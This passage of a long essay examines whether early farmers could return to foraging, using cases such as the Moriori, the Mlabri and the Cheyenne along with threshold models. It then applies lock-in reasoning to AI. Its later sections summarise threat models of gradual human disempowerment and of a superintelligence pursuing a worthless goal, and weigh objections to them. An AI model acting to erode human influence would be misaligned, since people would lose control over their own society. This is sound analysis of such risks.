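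The method can also provide evidence that foragers had not recently been farmers. The Punan of Borneo were another people who some scholars thought had once farmed. If they descended from Austronesian-speaking farmers who arrived by sea, their genomes should resemble those of such farmers in Taiwan and the Philippines. Kusuma, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *Deep ancestry of Bornean hunter-gatherers supports long-term local ancestry dynamics*, found that the lineage of the Punan Batu split off before the time of a person who died off the coast of China about 7,500 years ago. Farming reached Borneo much later. The Punan Batu also lacked the mainland Asian ancestry common among Borneo's farmers. Kusuma and colleagues concluded that the three Punan groups they studied were not farmers who had recently turned to foraging.

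The Ache of Paraguay fall in between. They were foragers who speak a Tupi language. Either foragers adopted the language, or farmers fled into the forest and lost their farming skills. Padilla-Iglesias and Derkx (2024), in *Hunter–gatherer genetics research*, report that the Ache are genetically closer to Tupi peoples than to the foragers who might have adopted the language, which favours the second account, as does Ache mythology. Padilla-Iglesias and Derkx also warn that such findings have consequences for living people. A government can use evidence that a group took up foraging recently to weaken its claim to land, while the result for the Punan Batu may help them protect their forest.

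Padilla-Iglesias and Derkx judge that the Mlabri "most likely" came from farmers, and that seems right. Waters's objection still matters for estimating how much the founders gave up. If they came from villages that got much of their food from the forest, they already knew how to live there and gave up only gardening. The rice trade also meant that they never had to go entirely without farmers' food.

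### The Chatham Islands

When Polynesians settled New Zealand around the thirteenth century, they brought kūmara (sweet potato), taro, yams and other tropical crops. People had reached the Chathams by about 1500. Most researchers think they sailed from New Zealand, because their language was closely related to Māori and their tools resembled early New Zealand ones, although some Moriori traditions tell of older inhabitants and of voyages from further away. None of the tropical crops would grow in the islands' cool, windy climate.

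The Moriori lived mainly from the sea, on seals, fish, shellfish and seabirds, and they gathered eels and fern root inland. They also planted one food tree, the kōpi, which their ancestors had brought from New Zealand. Its kernels are poisonous until cooked and soaked. Tending these groves was a form of cultivation, but a small part of an economy based on wild food, and the Moriori had no livestock. They moved much further from agriculture than Britain's early farmers, who gave up cereals but kept their cattle.

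The seas around the Chatham Islands were extremely productive. When a British ship arrived in 1791, about 2,000 people lived there, roughly two per square kilometre, which is a high density for foragers. Oota and colleagues cite the Moriori and the Māori of New Zealand's South Island as probably the best-known case of farmers becoming foragers, and attribute the change to abundant seafood and the failure of tropical crops.

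The evidence that a people gave up farming is stronger for the Moriori than for the Mlabri. The Moriori were Polynesians, and archaeologists have found no sign that an unrelated foraging people lived on the Chatham Islands before them. It is less clear that they gave up farming on the islands. If the settlers came from southern New Zealand, they may have been living mostly by foraging before they sailed. Once they landed, they had little choice. The islands had no trees large enough for ocean-going canoes, so later generations could not easily fetch new crops or leave for a warmer place, and they were about as locked into foraging as Harari's villagers were into growing wheat.

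That ended in 1835, when about 900 Māori of the Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama tribes arrived on a European ship with guns and seed potatoes. Wars had driven them from their land in the North Island. The Moriori had an old law against killing, and after a council they decided to keep it and offer to share the islands. The invaders killed perhaps 300 of them and enslaved the rest. Violence, forced labour and disease reduced the Moriori from some 1,700 in 1835 to 101 in 1862. In 2020 their descendants signed a settlement with the New Zealand government over its failure to protect the Moriori.

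Diamond retells this history in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) as a small-scale example of farmers overwhelming foragers. It fits his claim that foragers lose their land to farming neighbours, even though the invaders were fewer than the Moriori. The invaders won because they had muskets and experience of war, and because the Moriori refused to fight. They also had potatoes, a crop from the cool highlands of the Andes that suited the climate, and they made the Moriori grow them for sale to passing ships. Foraging had been the only practical way to live on the Chathams for three centuries, but European contact made farming practical within a few decades.

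### The South Island

Māori in the South Island had more choice. They could grow kūmara roughly as far south as Banks Peninsula, near modern Christchurch. Further south they hunted seals and moa, which were large flightless birds, until they had wiped out the moa. After that they relied on fish, smaller birds, fern root and the sugary stems of the cabbage tree. Communities that did not farm traded preserved seabirds for kūmara from the north.

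People also took kūmara further south. *Archaeological science meets Māori knowledge to model pre-Columbian sweet potato* reports storage pits for the crop at Pūrākaunui, on the Otago coast, which people built and used between about 1430 and 1460. The proposed explanation is that people brought the technique from a warmer part of New Zealand after the large birds had gone. They later abandoned the pits, perhaps because of a colder climate or political upheaval, and the loss of the crop is a prominent subject in southern Māori traditions. The pits are evidence that people stored kūmara there, but they may have brought some of it in instead of growing it. If they did grow it, this was a short experiment with cultivation that local people gave up, like those that Graeber and Wengrow imagine in the Fertile Crescent. Southern Māori returned to growing food early in the nineteenth century, when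 they began planting potatoes and selling them to European ships.

### Few people and plenty of wild food

The founders of the Mlabri and the first Moriori settlers of the Chathams were so few that wild food could easily feed them, so nobody had to starve for the group to give up farming, unlike the ten villagers in Harari's example. The Mlabri had a large forest that nobody was farming, and the Moriori had seal colonies that nobody had hunted.

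We know of these groups partly because they survived. Other families must have left their villages over the centuries and died, or gone back after a hard winter, without founding a separate people for geneticists to study. So the Mlabri show that a handful of outcasts could live by foraging for centuries, but we can't tell from them how often such attempts succeeded.

The societies these groups left kept farming, the Htin in the hills and the tens of thousands of Māori in the North Island, who grew kūmara. The few who left could live from a forest or a distant shore because the rest stayed in their fields. If whole villages had followed them, the game and seals would soon have run short.

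## When reversal was possible and when it stopped

The table sorts the possible reversals by the five questions set out at the start. It leaves out people who never gave anything up, such as the foragers of the Rhine delta, and farmers who only changed crops or moved away, such as the families who left Cahokia.

| Case | People or region? | What did they give up? | Chosen or forced? | How long? | What ended it? |
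|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohalo II, about 21,000 BC | Unknown | Small-scale sowing, if they sowed at all | Unknown | Perhaps 10,000 years | Later people began to cultivate |
| Britain, from about 3350 BC | Mostly a people | Most cereals, but not livestock | Bad harvests at first, later perhaps choice | About 900 years with almost no cereals | Newcomers from about 2450 BC, then large-scale arable farming from 1500 BC |
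| East-central Sweden, from about 3300 BC | Mostly a region | Nearly all farming | Unknown | About 1,000 years | Unclear |
| Zealand, from about 2800 BC | Probably a people | Some farming, for more hunting | Unknown | About 450 years | Heavier farming, perhaps by the same people |
| Great Salt Lake marshes, after AD 1150 | Probably a people | Maize | Probably drought, with wild food close by | Centuries | European settlement |
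| Rest of Utah, by about 1300 | Region | Maize | Drought, perhaps also newcomers | Centuries in most places | European settlement |
| Casarabe mounds, about 1400 | Region | Intensive maize farming | Unknown | It never resumed | – |
| Crow, from the 15th to 17th century | People | Food crops, but not tobacco | Unknown | Two centuries or more | Reservations |
| Cheyenne, by about 1830 | People | Planting, though they still traded for maize | War and smallpox, but also horses | About 50 years | Loss of the bison, and reservations |
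| Sirionó and Guajá | People (probable for the Guajá) | Most or all crops | Forced | Decades, perhaps centuries | Governments and missionaries |
| Western Parakanã, from about 1900 | People | Gardens | Partly chosen | Decades | Government contact |
| Mlabri | Probably a people | Gardens | Perhaps expelled | 500 to 1,000 years | Settled life in recent times |
| Moriori, by about 1500 | People | All crops except kōpi trees | Forced by climate | About 300 years | Invasion in 1835 |
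| Southern Māori, after about 1460 | People | Kūmara, if they grew it | Cold or politics | About 350 years | They planted potatoes |

The Cheyenne gave up farming, which is enough to show that a farming people could stop. But most of the groups that stopped were small, and some had just lost many of their members. None was a crowded farming population that went back to wild food without shrinking. In Britain, the largest well-studied case, the population fell to perhaps a quarter of its earlier size.

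The last column is less informative than it looks. We know most about the reversals of the past three centuries because Europeans were there to describe them, but they also ended many of them. On Zealand and in southern New Zealand, though, people seem to have returned to growing food of their own accord.

### The threshold model

Lenton and Scheffer (2024), in *Spread of the cycles*, offer an explanation of why population density matters so much. When few people live in an area, foraging yields more food for the same work than farming. As the population grows, people have to hunt and gather in poorer places, so each extra forager brings back less. Early farmers had plenty of spare land, so each extra farmer produced about as much as the last. At some density, it therefore becomes worth growing a few crops alongside foraging.

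This first step is reversible. If the population falls, wild food becomes more plentiful or crops do badly, people can return to foraging. Lenton and Scheffer cite *The Dawn of Everything* as evidence that some did. But farming feeds more people per square kilometre, because a field holds far more edible plants than a forest. Lenton and Scheffer argue that once the population has outgrown what the surrounding wild food could support, a "ratchet effect" can lock agriculture in.

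For each of these steps, they cite *From Foraging To Farming* (Weisdorf 2005), a survey of theories about the origin of farming by the economist Jacob Weisdorf. The working paper that preceded it, *From Foraging to Farming* (Weisdorf 2003), sets out the model as a diagram of how much food one more worker adds. The line for foraging is flat while people can still move to empty land and then slopes down, while the line for farming is flat throughout. Where the two lines cross, extra workers begin to farm and the number of foragers stops growing. The conclusion would be the same if farming returns also fell, as long as they fell less steeply. People give up foraging altogether only if farming adds more food than foraging even for the first forager.

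Weisdorf mentions the ratchet separately from this diagram, when discussing archaeologists who thought that population pressure had caused people to take up farming. He accepts that once a population has grown, it cannot return to less intensive ways of getting food, but adds that it is hard to tell whether population growth led to farming or the reverse. Lenton and Scheffer combine the ratchet with the diagram. The combination makes sense, but they present it as a way of organising existing hypotheses and do not test it against any archaeological case.

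### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A valley has *n* hundred people. If they all forage and share the food equally, each gets 4 − 2*n* units. A farmer gets 2 units however many others farm, and a person needs 1 unit to survive.

With 50 people, foraging gives 3 units each, so nobody has a reason to farm. Farming starts when foraging gives no more than farming does:

4 − 2*n* = 2, so *n* = 1, or 100 people.

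If the valley grows to 120 people, 100 of them forage, 20 farm, and everybody gets 2 units. They can still stop. If all 120 went back to foraging, each would get 1.6 units, a fifth less than before but well above what they need. A full return remains possible until foraging gives each person just enough to survive:

4 − 2*n* = 1, so *n* = 1.5, or 150 people.

With 175 people, a full return would leave everyone with half a unit, and many would starve. (If only 100 of them hunted and shared the catch with the rest, wild food could feed up to 200, because in this valley each hunter beyond the first hundred reduces the total catch. People would have to agree to hunt less while they were hungry.)

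When the invented valley has between 100 and 150 people, they farm because it makes them better off, but they could survive without it. Harari's argument leaves out this range. Ten of his 110 villagers would have to starve only if wild food could feed no more than 100 people. If 110 people in the invented valley stopped farming, each would eat a tenth less.

The example also shows that people can become locked in to farming while they still get most of their food from the wild. At 150 people, 100 forage and 50 farm, so farming supplies only a third of the food. The share of crops in a group's diet is therefore a poor guide to whether the group could have stopped farming.

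How wide the reversible range is depends on the place. Suppose foraging gives *a* − *bn*, farming gives *w*, and survival takes *s*. Farming starts at (*a* − *w*)/*b* and a full return becomes impossible above (*a* − *s*)/*b*, so the distance between them is

(*w* − *s*)/*b*.

The range is wide where farming feeds people well and where wild food declines slowly as the population grows, as it might beside a rich river or sea. If people take up crops only when they are close to starving, *w* is barely more than *s*, and they are locked in almost as soon as they start. So farmers who began when they were well fed could have stopped much more easily than those who began out of hunger.

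The faster a population grows, the sooner it crosses the range. Weisdorf cites estimates of 4.5 million people in the world when farming began and 170 million some 8,000 years later, or growth of about 0.045 per cent a year. At that rate, the valley would take about 900 years to grow from 100 people to 150. At half of one per cent a year, it would take about 80. Early farmers could therefore have had anything from a few generations to many centuries to give up farming.

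Weisdorf's model assumes that people put each worker where that worker adds the most food. Tisdell and Svizzero (2017), in *Optimization Theories of the Transition from Foraging to Agriculture*, doubt this, because most foragers shared their catch and would have noticed the average more than what one extra hunter added. They conclude that sharing would have delayed farming. In the valley, people who wanted the most food in total would start farming when there were 50 of them, because from then on an extra forager adds less than 2 units. People who looked only at their equal shares would wait until there were 100. The limit of 150 doesn't change, because it depends on how many people can live by foraging alone.

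### Ways back

In Weisdorf's diagram, people can start farming because wild food becomes scarcer, crops become more productive, or the population grows. Each of these changes can also reverse.

People locked into farming can leave it if their population falls far enough. If a valley of 200 people shrank to 50, each would get 3 units from foraging, more than they ever got from their fields. Britain's population shrank by about this proportion, and epidemics had killed most of the Sirionó before Holmberg met them. The lock-in therefore lasts only while the population stays large, though people who leave farming because of famine or disease have hardly made a free choice.

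Better hunting or gathering can also make a return possible without anybody dying. If horses raised the valley's foraging returns to 6 − 2*n*, people would have no reason to farm until their population reached 200, and they could live without farming up to 250. Something like this happened to the Cheyenne. But in a model by the economist Vernon Smith, described by Weisdorf, better hunters catch more at first and then thin out the herds, which eventually makes farming more attractive. The abandoned orchards of Amazonia were a more lasting gain, because picking fruit does not use up the trees.

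Crops can fail too, and the result depends on how many people live there. Suppose drought destroys the valley's entire harvest. If 120 people live there, they go back to wild food and get 1.6 units each. If 250 live there, wild food can't feed them all however they organise the hunting, and at least 50 must leave or die. This may be why failed maize harvests had different results beside the marshes of the Great Salt Lake than in the crowded farming areas elsewhere in Utah.

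The limit can also fall to the size of the population. In the model of Angourakis and colleagues, the number of people that other foods can feed (*B* in the equation given earlier) can differ between people who are more and less committed to a crop. If farmers' grandchildren no longer know how to hunt, *B* is smaller for them than it was for their grandparents in the same valley. Clearing forest for fields and killing off large animals, as people in New Zealand did with the moa, reduce *B* for everyone. Harari's first reason why nobody went back was that people had forgotten how they once lived, and this can lock them in even if their population does not grow.

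Even where the threshold left people able to stop farming, they did not always stop. The Mandan who survived the epidemic of 1837 could have lived on bison, but they went on planting. Tisdell and Svizzero suggest that people often kept to a way of life as long as it gave them an acceptable living, and that in some societies a person's work was so central to their identity that changing it was unthinkable. They offer this as a reason foragers were slow to take up farming, but it would also make farmers slow to give it up.

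### Problems with the model

The model explains the ratchet better than it explains why people took up farming. The economist Samuel Bowles calculated that early farming produced only about three-fifths as much food as foraging (Associated Press, 2011). If he is right, people began to farm before it produced more food than foraging. Bowles thinks they did so for social and demographic reasons, and that farming spread because it helped populations grow and gave them military power.

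Skeletons raise another, smaller difficulty. If crowding had forced foragers into farming, their bones should show signs of hunger just before farming began. Weisdorf reports that they do not, and that in some places the last foragers were clearly healthier than the first farmers. This is good evidence against a food crisis, but it counts less against the threshold model, because people in the valley start to farm when each still has twice as much food as they need.

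Pryor (2004), in *From Foraging to Farming*, is even more sceptical and finds most major theories of the shift to farming either untestable or inconsistent with the evidence. He argues that people could grow some food while still moving about to hunt and gather, so the exact origins of agriculture do not seem important. He thinks the question to explain is why certain societies came to depend much more on farming between 10,000 and 2,000 years ago.

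Lenton and Scheffer answer that question with feedback loops, in which a change leads to more of the same change. People who settle can have more children, and the extra children need more crops. Children can do useful work in the fields but rarely on a hunt. More people also produce more inventions, which improve farming and so feed more people. For this last loop, Lenton and Scheffer cite an estimated strength, or gain, of about 0.25. If "gain" has its usual meaning, an initial increase in population ends up about a third larger than it would have without the loop. That is too weak to cause runaway growth by itself, so other loops would have had to contribute.

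Weisdorf describes a feedback loop in a 1989 model by the economist Luis Locay. As land becomes scarcer, families gain less by moving around, so they settle, which makes children easier to raise. Under some conditions, parents then have more children, which makes land even scarcer.

Guzmán and Weisdorf (2010) reach Diamond's conclusion with a mathematical model. In the model, people are lured into farming in the short run, but by the time birth rates return to their old level, there are more people, who eat worse and work longer than their foraging ancestors did. This shows that sensible decisions at each step could have led to a result that nobody would have chosen, but it doesn't show when, or whether, a particular people became unable to go back.

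### Smith and Bellwood on mixed economies

Bruce Smith regards the mixed economy as a stable way of life, while Peter Bellwood regards agriculture as an irreversible commitment, yet both relied on Murdock's atlas of recent societies. Denham and Donohue attribute the disagreement to the regions that interested each scholar. Bellwood's account fits the cereal and livestock regions of Africa and Eurasia. The scholars who did most to describe mixed economies, including Smith, mostly worked in North America or the wet tropics.

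Mixed economies are common in the same places today. Denham and Donohue find them along the northern edge of the central African rainforest, from eastern South Asia into mainland Southeast Asia, around New Guinea and in the South American lowlands. In North America they cluster in the Southwest and the Mississippi basin.

The threshold model gives a plausible reason. Where wild food is plentiful close to the gardens, a family can farm and forage from the same house, and population growth reduces its wild food only slowly. Tisdell and Svizzero point out that foragers who range over a large territory cannot do this, because somebody has to stay with the crops, and the farmers then have little wild food to fall back on if the harvest fails. They also argue that clearing land may take a whole community, and that a small group that settles alone may die out or be raided. Bellwood's comparison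 with the Rubicon may therefore hold in dry, open country, even with a small population, but not on a tropical riverbank.

A stable mixed economy need not be reversible. A people who get 64 per cent of their food from farming, the average among growers of root and tree crops, may combine it with fishing for a thousand years and still be far too numerous to live without farming. In the invented valley, farming reaches 64 per cent only when there are about 280 people, long after the population has grown too large to give it up. Smith could therefore be right that such economies last, and Harari could also be right that many of their people could not have stopped farming.

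Denham and Donohue, who warn against reading these patterns back into prehistory, also report other scholars' doubts about the data. Murdock did not make clear how he worked out the percentages, and he had to file activities such as tending wild sago palms under either gathering or cultivation. Denham and Donohue suggest using the atlas only as a reason to expect variety, since people today combine farming and foraging in such different ways that early farmers are unlikely to have all done it the same way.

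### Whether a slow trap is still a trap

Scheidel accepts the slow start and the reversals but thinks they change little: "Even a trap that was slow in closing was, in the end, a trap." Population growth made the alternatives less feasible, and sudden environmental shocks could have had a similar effect. Full-time farmers were also worth raiding and hard to move because they had buildings, heavy equipment, seed grain and food stores.

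Graeber and Wengrow had already considered this objection in *The Dawn of Everything*. They grant that it is reasonable to ask whether the long-term effects of farming matter more than its hesitant beginnings, since farming had spread almost everywhere by 2,500 years ago. But they answer that nobody can skip from the beginning of the story to the end and assume they know "what happened in the middle". Scheidel quotes the passage and calls it a fair point.

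The two positions are compatible. Suppose communities moved freely between farming and foraging, but in each century one in twenty of those still able to switch outgrew its wild food and could no longer go back. About 79 per cent would be locked in after 3,000 years and about 92 per cent after 5,000. Most communities would have been able to return to foraging for a very long time, but nearly all would eventually have lost that option. The one-in-twenty rate is invented too, but the example shows why a long delay is not evidence that the trap was harmless.

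Scheidel goes further and says that planting a single seed was, in the end, a point of no return. That is true of humanity as a whole, but not of the people who did the planting. The ancestors of the Cheyenne planted maize, and the Cheyenne of 1840 hunted bison. Scheidel is right that the slow start makes little difference to why we farm today, but Graeber and Wengrow are right that it mattered for early cultivators, because it gave them a thousand years in which they could stop.

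In *A False Dawn?*, the historian Guha doubts that people who stopped farming usually did so to protect their freedom, and points instead to drought, raids and poor yields. In medieval Europe, farmers harvested only three or four grains of the main cereals for every grain they sowed, so they had to save a quarter to a third of the crop as seed. At three to one, a harvest a third smaller than normal halves the food, because the family still needs as much seed. Peasants who ate the seed then had to starve, leave to look for wild food or sell themselves into debt slavery. Early farming may have been just as precarious. But this argument works best for people who already depended on grain. A family that got a tenth of its food from a garden could lose the whole harvest without facing such a choice.

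The table supports Guha more often than it supports Graeber and Wengrow. Where we have some idea why a reversal happened, the causes usually include war, disease or bad weather. The western Parakanã and the Cheyenne had some choice, and the British may have had more once the weather improved.

### What neighbours did to local reversals

One community can give up farming without slowing the spread of farming worldwide. By the estimates Weisdorf cites, world population grew almost fortyfold in the 8,000 years after farming began, while most of the groups in the table numbered between a few dozen and a few thousand people. To reverse the worldwide trend, foragers would have had to keep outnumbering farmers, or take land back from them faster than farmers cleared it.

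Lenton and Scheffer describe how the opposite could happen without anybody planning it. Denser populations tend to spread into emptier land. Farmers burn forest, and their animals eat the young trees, so the land stays open and holds less wild food. If neighbours cleared half of the invented valley, the most people who could live there by foraging would drop from 150 to 75. A community that had kept its numbers low enough to stop farming whenever it liked could lose that freedom because of what its neighbours did.

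Limiting population could even be a disadvantage. Weisdorf summarises an argument by the economic historians Douglass North and Robert Thomas that bands which matched their numbers to their food would lose out to bands that encouraged growth, because larger groups were better at keeping others off their land. Harari's third reason, that one farming band was enough to overwhelm a region, is a stronger version of the same idea. It helps explain how people with every reason to stay within the reversible range might still have left it.

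States widened the difference in numbers. Lenton and Scheffer cite an estimate that farming states had three times the population density of farming regions without a state, and note that their harvests could support armies. Scheidel notes that the earliest large-scale societies all arose where people had domesticated plants early on. Some early centres of domestication produced none, and he says their crops stored badly, were hard for rulers to seize or yielded little. His examples include bananas, yams and taro in New Guinea and manioc in Amazonia. Amazonian peoples may have kept their mixed economies for so long partly because few of them lived next to a state that fed its soldiers on grain.

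*The global geography of human subsistence* (Gavin, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a society's neighbours help to predict how it gets its food. Using only data from 1860 to 1960, the study classed 818 societies by the source of more than 56 per cent of their food. Plant farming was the main source for 504, foraging for 270 and herding for 44. The main food sources of a society's ten nearest neighbours helped to predict its own, as did the environment and political organisation. This result fits the idea that neighbours influence each other, but it doesn't show whether they do so by conquest, trade or example. It also can't settle the argument between Smith and Bellwood, because the study left out societies with no dominant source.

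The 270 foraging societies also show that farmers did not always displace neighbouring foragers, or did not do so quickly. Foragers in the north-east Baltic lived beside herders for nearly a thousand years. On the Great Plains, mounted hunters expanded at the expense of more densely populated farming villages. Raids could also stop farmers from growing food. Guha quotes an account of the Huron, a farming people of the Great Lakes, who in 1649 burned their own villages and scattered as refugees after attacks had weakened them.

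Lenton and Scheffer describe something similar on the Eurasian steppe, where horses enabled nomadic herders to conquer farming states or force them to hand over goods. The herders wanted what the farmers produced, so they had good reason to keep the farmers farming, and their victories did not turn farmland back into hunting ground on any large scale.

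## What arguments about AI lock-in claim

Writers who think a transition to advanced AI would be irreversible give several reasons. Some argue that a technology becomes harder to leave as more people use it. Others expect those who decline AI to lose out to those who adopt it, or fear that people will forget how to manage without it. Another worry is that whoever controls advanced AI could use it to make their own rules permanent. These arguments don't rely on population growth, which can lock a village into farming once it has too many people to live on wild food, but is unlikely to lock anyone into AI.

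Writers on AI often compare its possible effects to those of farming. In 2016 the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compare several such definitions and suggest that every transformation of this kind involves "practically irreversible" change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources it has. Electricity is one of their examples, because getting rid of it now would very probably cause catastrophic loss of life, a constraint similar to the population ratchet in farming.

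They also give the QWERTY keyboard as an example of lock-in. People have used it since the 1870s, and switching would be a nuisance but would not kill anyone. Predictions of AI lock-in differ greatly in whether it would be more like dependence on the keyboard or on electricity.

### Increasing returns

Many products are worth more to each user when more people use them. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, gives the example of railways, which benefit more from a particular track gauge (the distance between the rails) if connecting lines use it too.

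The economist Brian Arthur modeled competition between two such technologies in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, four leading journals rejected his paper over six years because increasing returns seemed a rare curiosity. The Economic Journal published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

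In the model, buyers arrive one at a time in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone also gains from choosing what earlier buyers chose. Suppose *n* people already have A and *m* people have B. A buyer who naturally prefers B gets

*a* + *sn* from A, and *b* + *sm* from B,

where *b* is larger than *a*, and *s* is how much each earlier buyer adds to the value. This buyer will choose A anyway if *a* + *sn* is larger than *b* + *sm*, which happens when

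*n* − *m* > (*b* − *a*)/*s*.

Once A's lead passes this limit, even people who prefer B buy A, so the lead grows with every purchase and B never recovers. The same happens in reverse if B gets far enough ahead. Early chance events can therefore decide which technology wins, and the winner need not be the better one.

Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2010), in *Competing Technologies*, simulated this model with 10,000 buyers. They set *b* at 0.8, *a* at 0.2 and *s* at 0.01, so a lead of more than 60 buyers was enough for lock-in. Until then, the lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each purchase, and passing 60 takes about 3,700 purchases on average. As the theory predicts, all ten runs headed for lock-in, though not all reached it by the last buyer. When they halved *s*, lock-in often did not happen, because the required lead doubled to 120, which takes about 14,600 purchases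 on average, more than there were buyers.

They then tested whether a better product could break the lock-in. After A had won two-thirds of the market, they made B ten times as attractive as before and A a tenth as attractive. Buyers still chose A in every run. Even the people who most preferred B would now choose A if it led by more than 798 people, and with two-thirds of a market of 2,400, it led by 800. B won people back only after a further tenfold change.

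Small changes to the assumptions about buyers had a much larger effect. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar assumed that people cannot notice a difference smaller than 5 per cent of the market, and that they follow their own taste when they cannot see which technology is ahead. Lock-in disappeared in nine runs out of ten. A lead of 60 is more than 5 per cent of the market only while there are fewer than 1,200 buyers, and most runs don't produce such a lead that early. The result was similar when people switched only for a gain of at least 5 per cent. Lock-in in Arthur's model therefore depends on buyers arriving in large enough numbers, noticing slight advantages and acting on them at once.

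Governments can also affect lock-in. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009) argue in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories* that once a market and a technology have grown to fit each other, it usually takes a third force, such as political decisions, to separate them. Such a force can also strengthen lock-in, and railways are again an example. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory hastened the adoption of a single standard.

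Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, applies this reasoning to AI. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he suggests that early choices about training data, safety rules and whether companies release their models openly could leave "foundational imprints" on later systems. This is plausible, since developers build new models with the data, tools and habits of the old ones. But the argument concerns which kind of AI people will have. If people settled on a poor design, they could still switch AI off, or correct the mistake by changing standards, though that would be expensive.

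Economists also dispute how often people get stuck with something worse. According to an account on FindLaw, lock-in in Arthur's sense requires a better alternative that people know about and could switch to without great cost. If switching is expensive, staying with the old technology may be sensible. By this standard, many supposed examples are cases of path dependence, in which earlier choices shape later ones without making them irreversible.

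### Competition

Competition can also keep people using AI when they would prefer to stop. *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, is the best-known account of this kind of pressure. It describes multipolar traps, contests in which each competitor can get ahead by sacrificing something that everyone values. The others then have to make the same sacrifice to keep up, so everyone loses what they valued and nobody ends up ahead.

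Alexander's list includes farming, which Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*, a reader's summary, classes as a race to the bottom, along with families who need two incomes because other families have them. Citing Diamond, Alexander argues that even if foraging was the better life, people had to take up farming or lose to those who did. He thinks spare resources, physical limits and cooperation have so far kept such contests from destroying everything people value, but he expects new technology to weaken all three. In one of his worst cases, a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, pursues some worthless goal at the expense of everything else.

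Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish competitors, and that kindness can win if they are only 95 per cent selfish. Whether this is enough depends on how much a competitor loses by making a concession. If a country gives up some uses of AI and grows by 2 per cent a year while its rivals grow by 3 per cent, its economy will halve relative to theirs in about 70 years. A country whose neighbours leave it alone might accept this, but the loss could be too great for one that has to defend itself.

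In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming, which he, like Diamond, attributes to the farmers' greater numbers. Diamond called farming a mistake, but Assadi disagrees because nobody chose it for humanity as a whole. His explanation would hold even if every village could have stopped farming at any time, as long as those that stopped lost their land.

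Assadi thinks any one of three things could prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but make life worse. Countries could agree not to adopt them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its rivals. If competition would otherwise decide the outcome, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least as high as the chance that all three are missing. If each had an even chance of existing when the previous ones don't, the chance that all three are missing would be one in eight. Assadi offers no estimate, but he argues that nobody can dismiss the danger without being very confident about at least one of the three.

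Assadi also considers evidence on the other side. Many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, though nuclear power is generally safer and relaxing the rules would probably help their economies. These countries don't seem to have suffered much for it. Assadi thinks this freedom may not last, because it depends on people being far richer than survival requires, and on technology changing too quickly for the most competitive practices to displace the others. If growth and invention slowed, those practices would have more time to spread. That is possible, but the danger would then come only after a long period in which people could still choose differently.

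In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) think the process could begin much sooner, without any AI seizing power or even disobeying. They start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well mainly because they need people. Pay makes up about 60 per cent of the United States economy, and households do about 70 per cent of the spending, so companies have to employ people and sell them what they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology would die out if it destroyed all its followers.

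If AI can do these jobs better or more cheaply, a company that insists on human workers or close human supervision will lose business to one that doesn't. Countries will face the same pressure from their rivals. As people earn less, they have less influence over what the economy produces, and a government that can tax AI profits has less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to oil states, which can live off oil sales and depend little on their citizens' taxes. Police and armies that use AI could also make protest and rebellion harder.

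Kulveit and colleagues expect attempts to correct one part of this to put more strain on another. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, for example, but people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call the eventual loss of human influence "effectively irreversible". In the milder version, people stay rich but lose control over the direction of society. In the extreme version, they can no longer afford land, energy or food. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the extreme version as a flowchart, in which AI takes over paid work and people cannot pay for what they need to survive. It suggests that much of the remedy would be to manage how society adopts AI and make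 sure people's needs are met.

Jedlička's main criticism is that people in this story hardly resist. He says Kulveit and colleagues include many processes that make the danger worse but none that slow it down. Workers who lost their livelihoods to machines organised against them. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines between 1830 and 1834. Film and television writers went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects highly skilled workers to be even better at organising, and he thinks fear of advanced AI could change politics before the technology arrives. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity", which could slow AI down, stop it or speed it up.

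He also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere. The European Union has stricter laws on AI and more protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese state closely controls its companies. Different countries would probably adopt AI at different speeds, and some might reverse course.

The criticism is fair, because Kulveit and colleagues show how each pressure could lead to the next but not how strong any of them is. They do argue that people might not notice and stop the process, since the same pressures would weaken the governments and public debate needed to stop it. In one of their simplified projections, wages rise for some time before they collapse. If that happened, people might not object much until their labour no longer gave them bargaining power. Differences between countries also help less if the countries compete, because a cautious country could still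 fall behind.

Jedlička's historical examples show that people resist new machines, but not that resistance reverses the machines' adoption. He accepts that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. He also warns that past societies' escapes from dangerous technologies may give false comfort, because the societies that failed to escape did not survive to serve as examples. He thinks events could follow the gradual story for a long time before an uprising interrupted them.

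The competition argument is that competition can lock a whole society into AI even if every person in it could stop using it. This requires that people who stop are badly disadvantaged, that people cannot agree to stop together, and that both conditions last. A treaty that everybody kept would end the lock-in, however much AI the world was using. Kulveit and colleagues' claim of permanent disempowerment also requires that people lose the ability to make such a treaty. They suggest measuring human influence, limiting how much influence AI systems accumulate and strengthening human control, but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing disempowerment.

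### Loss of skill

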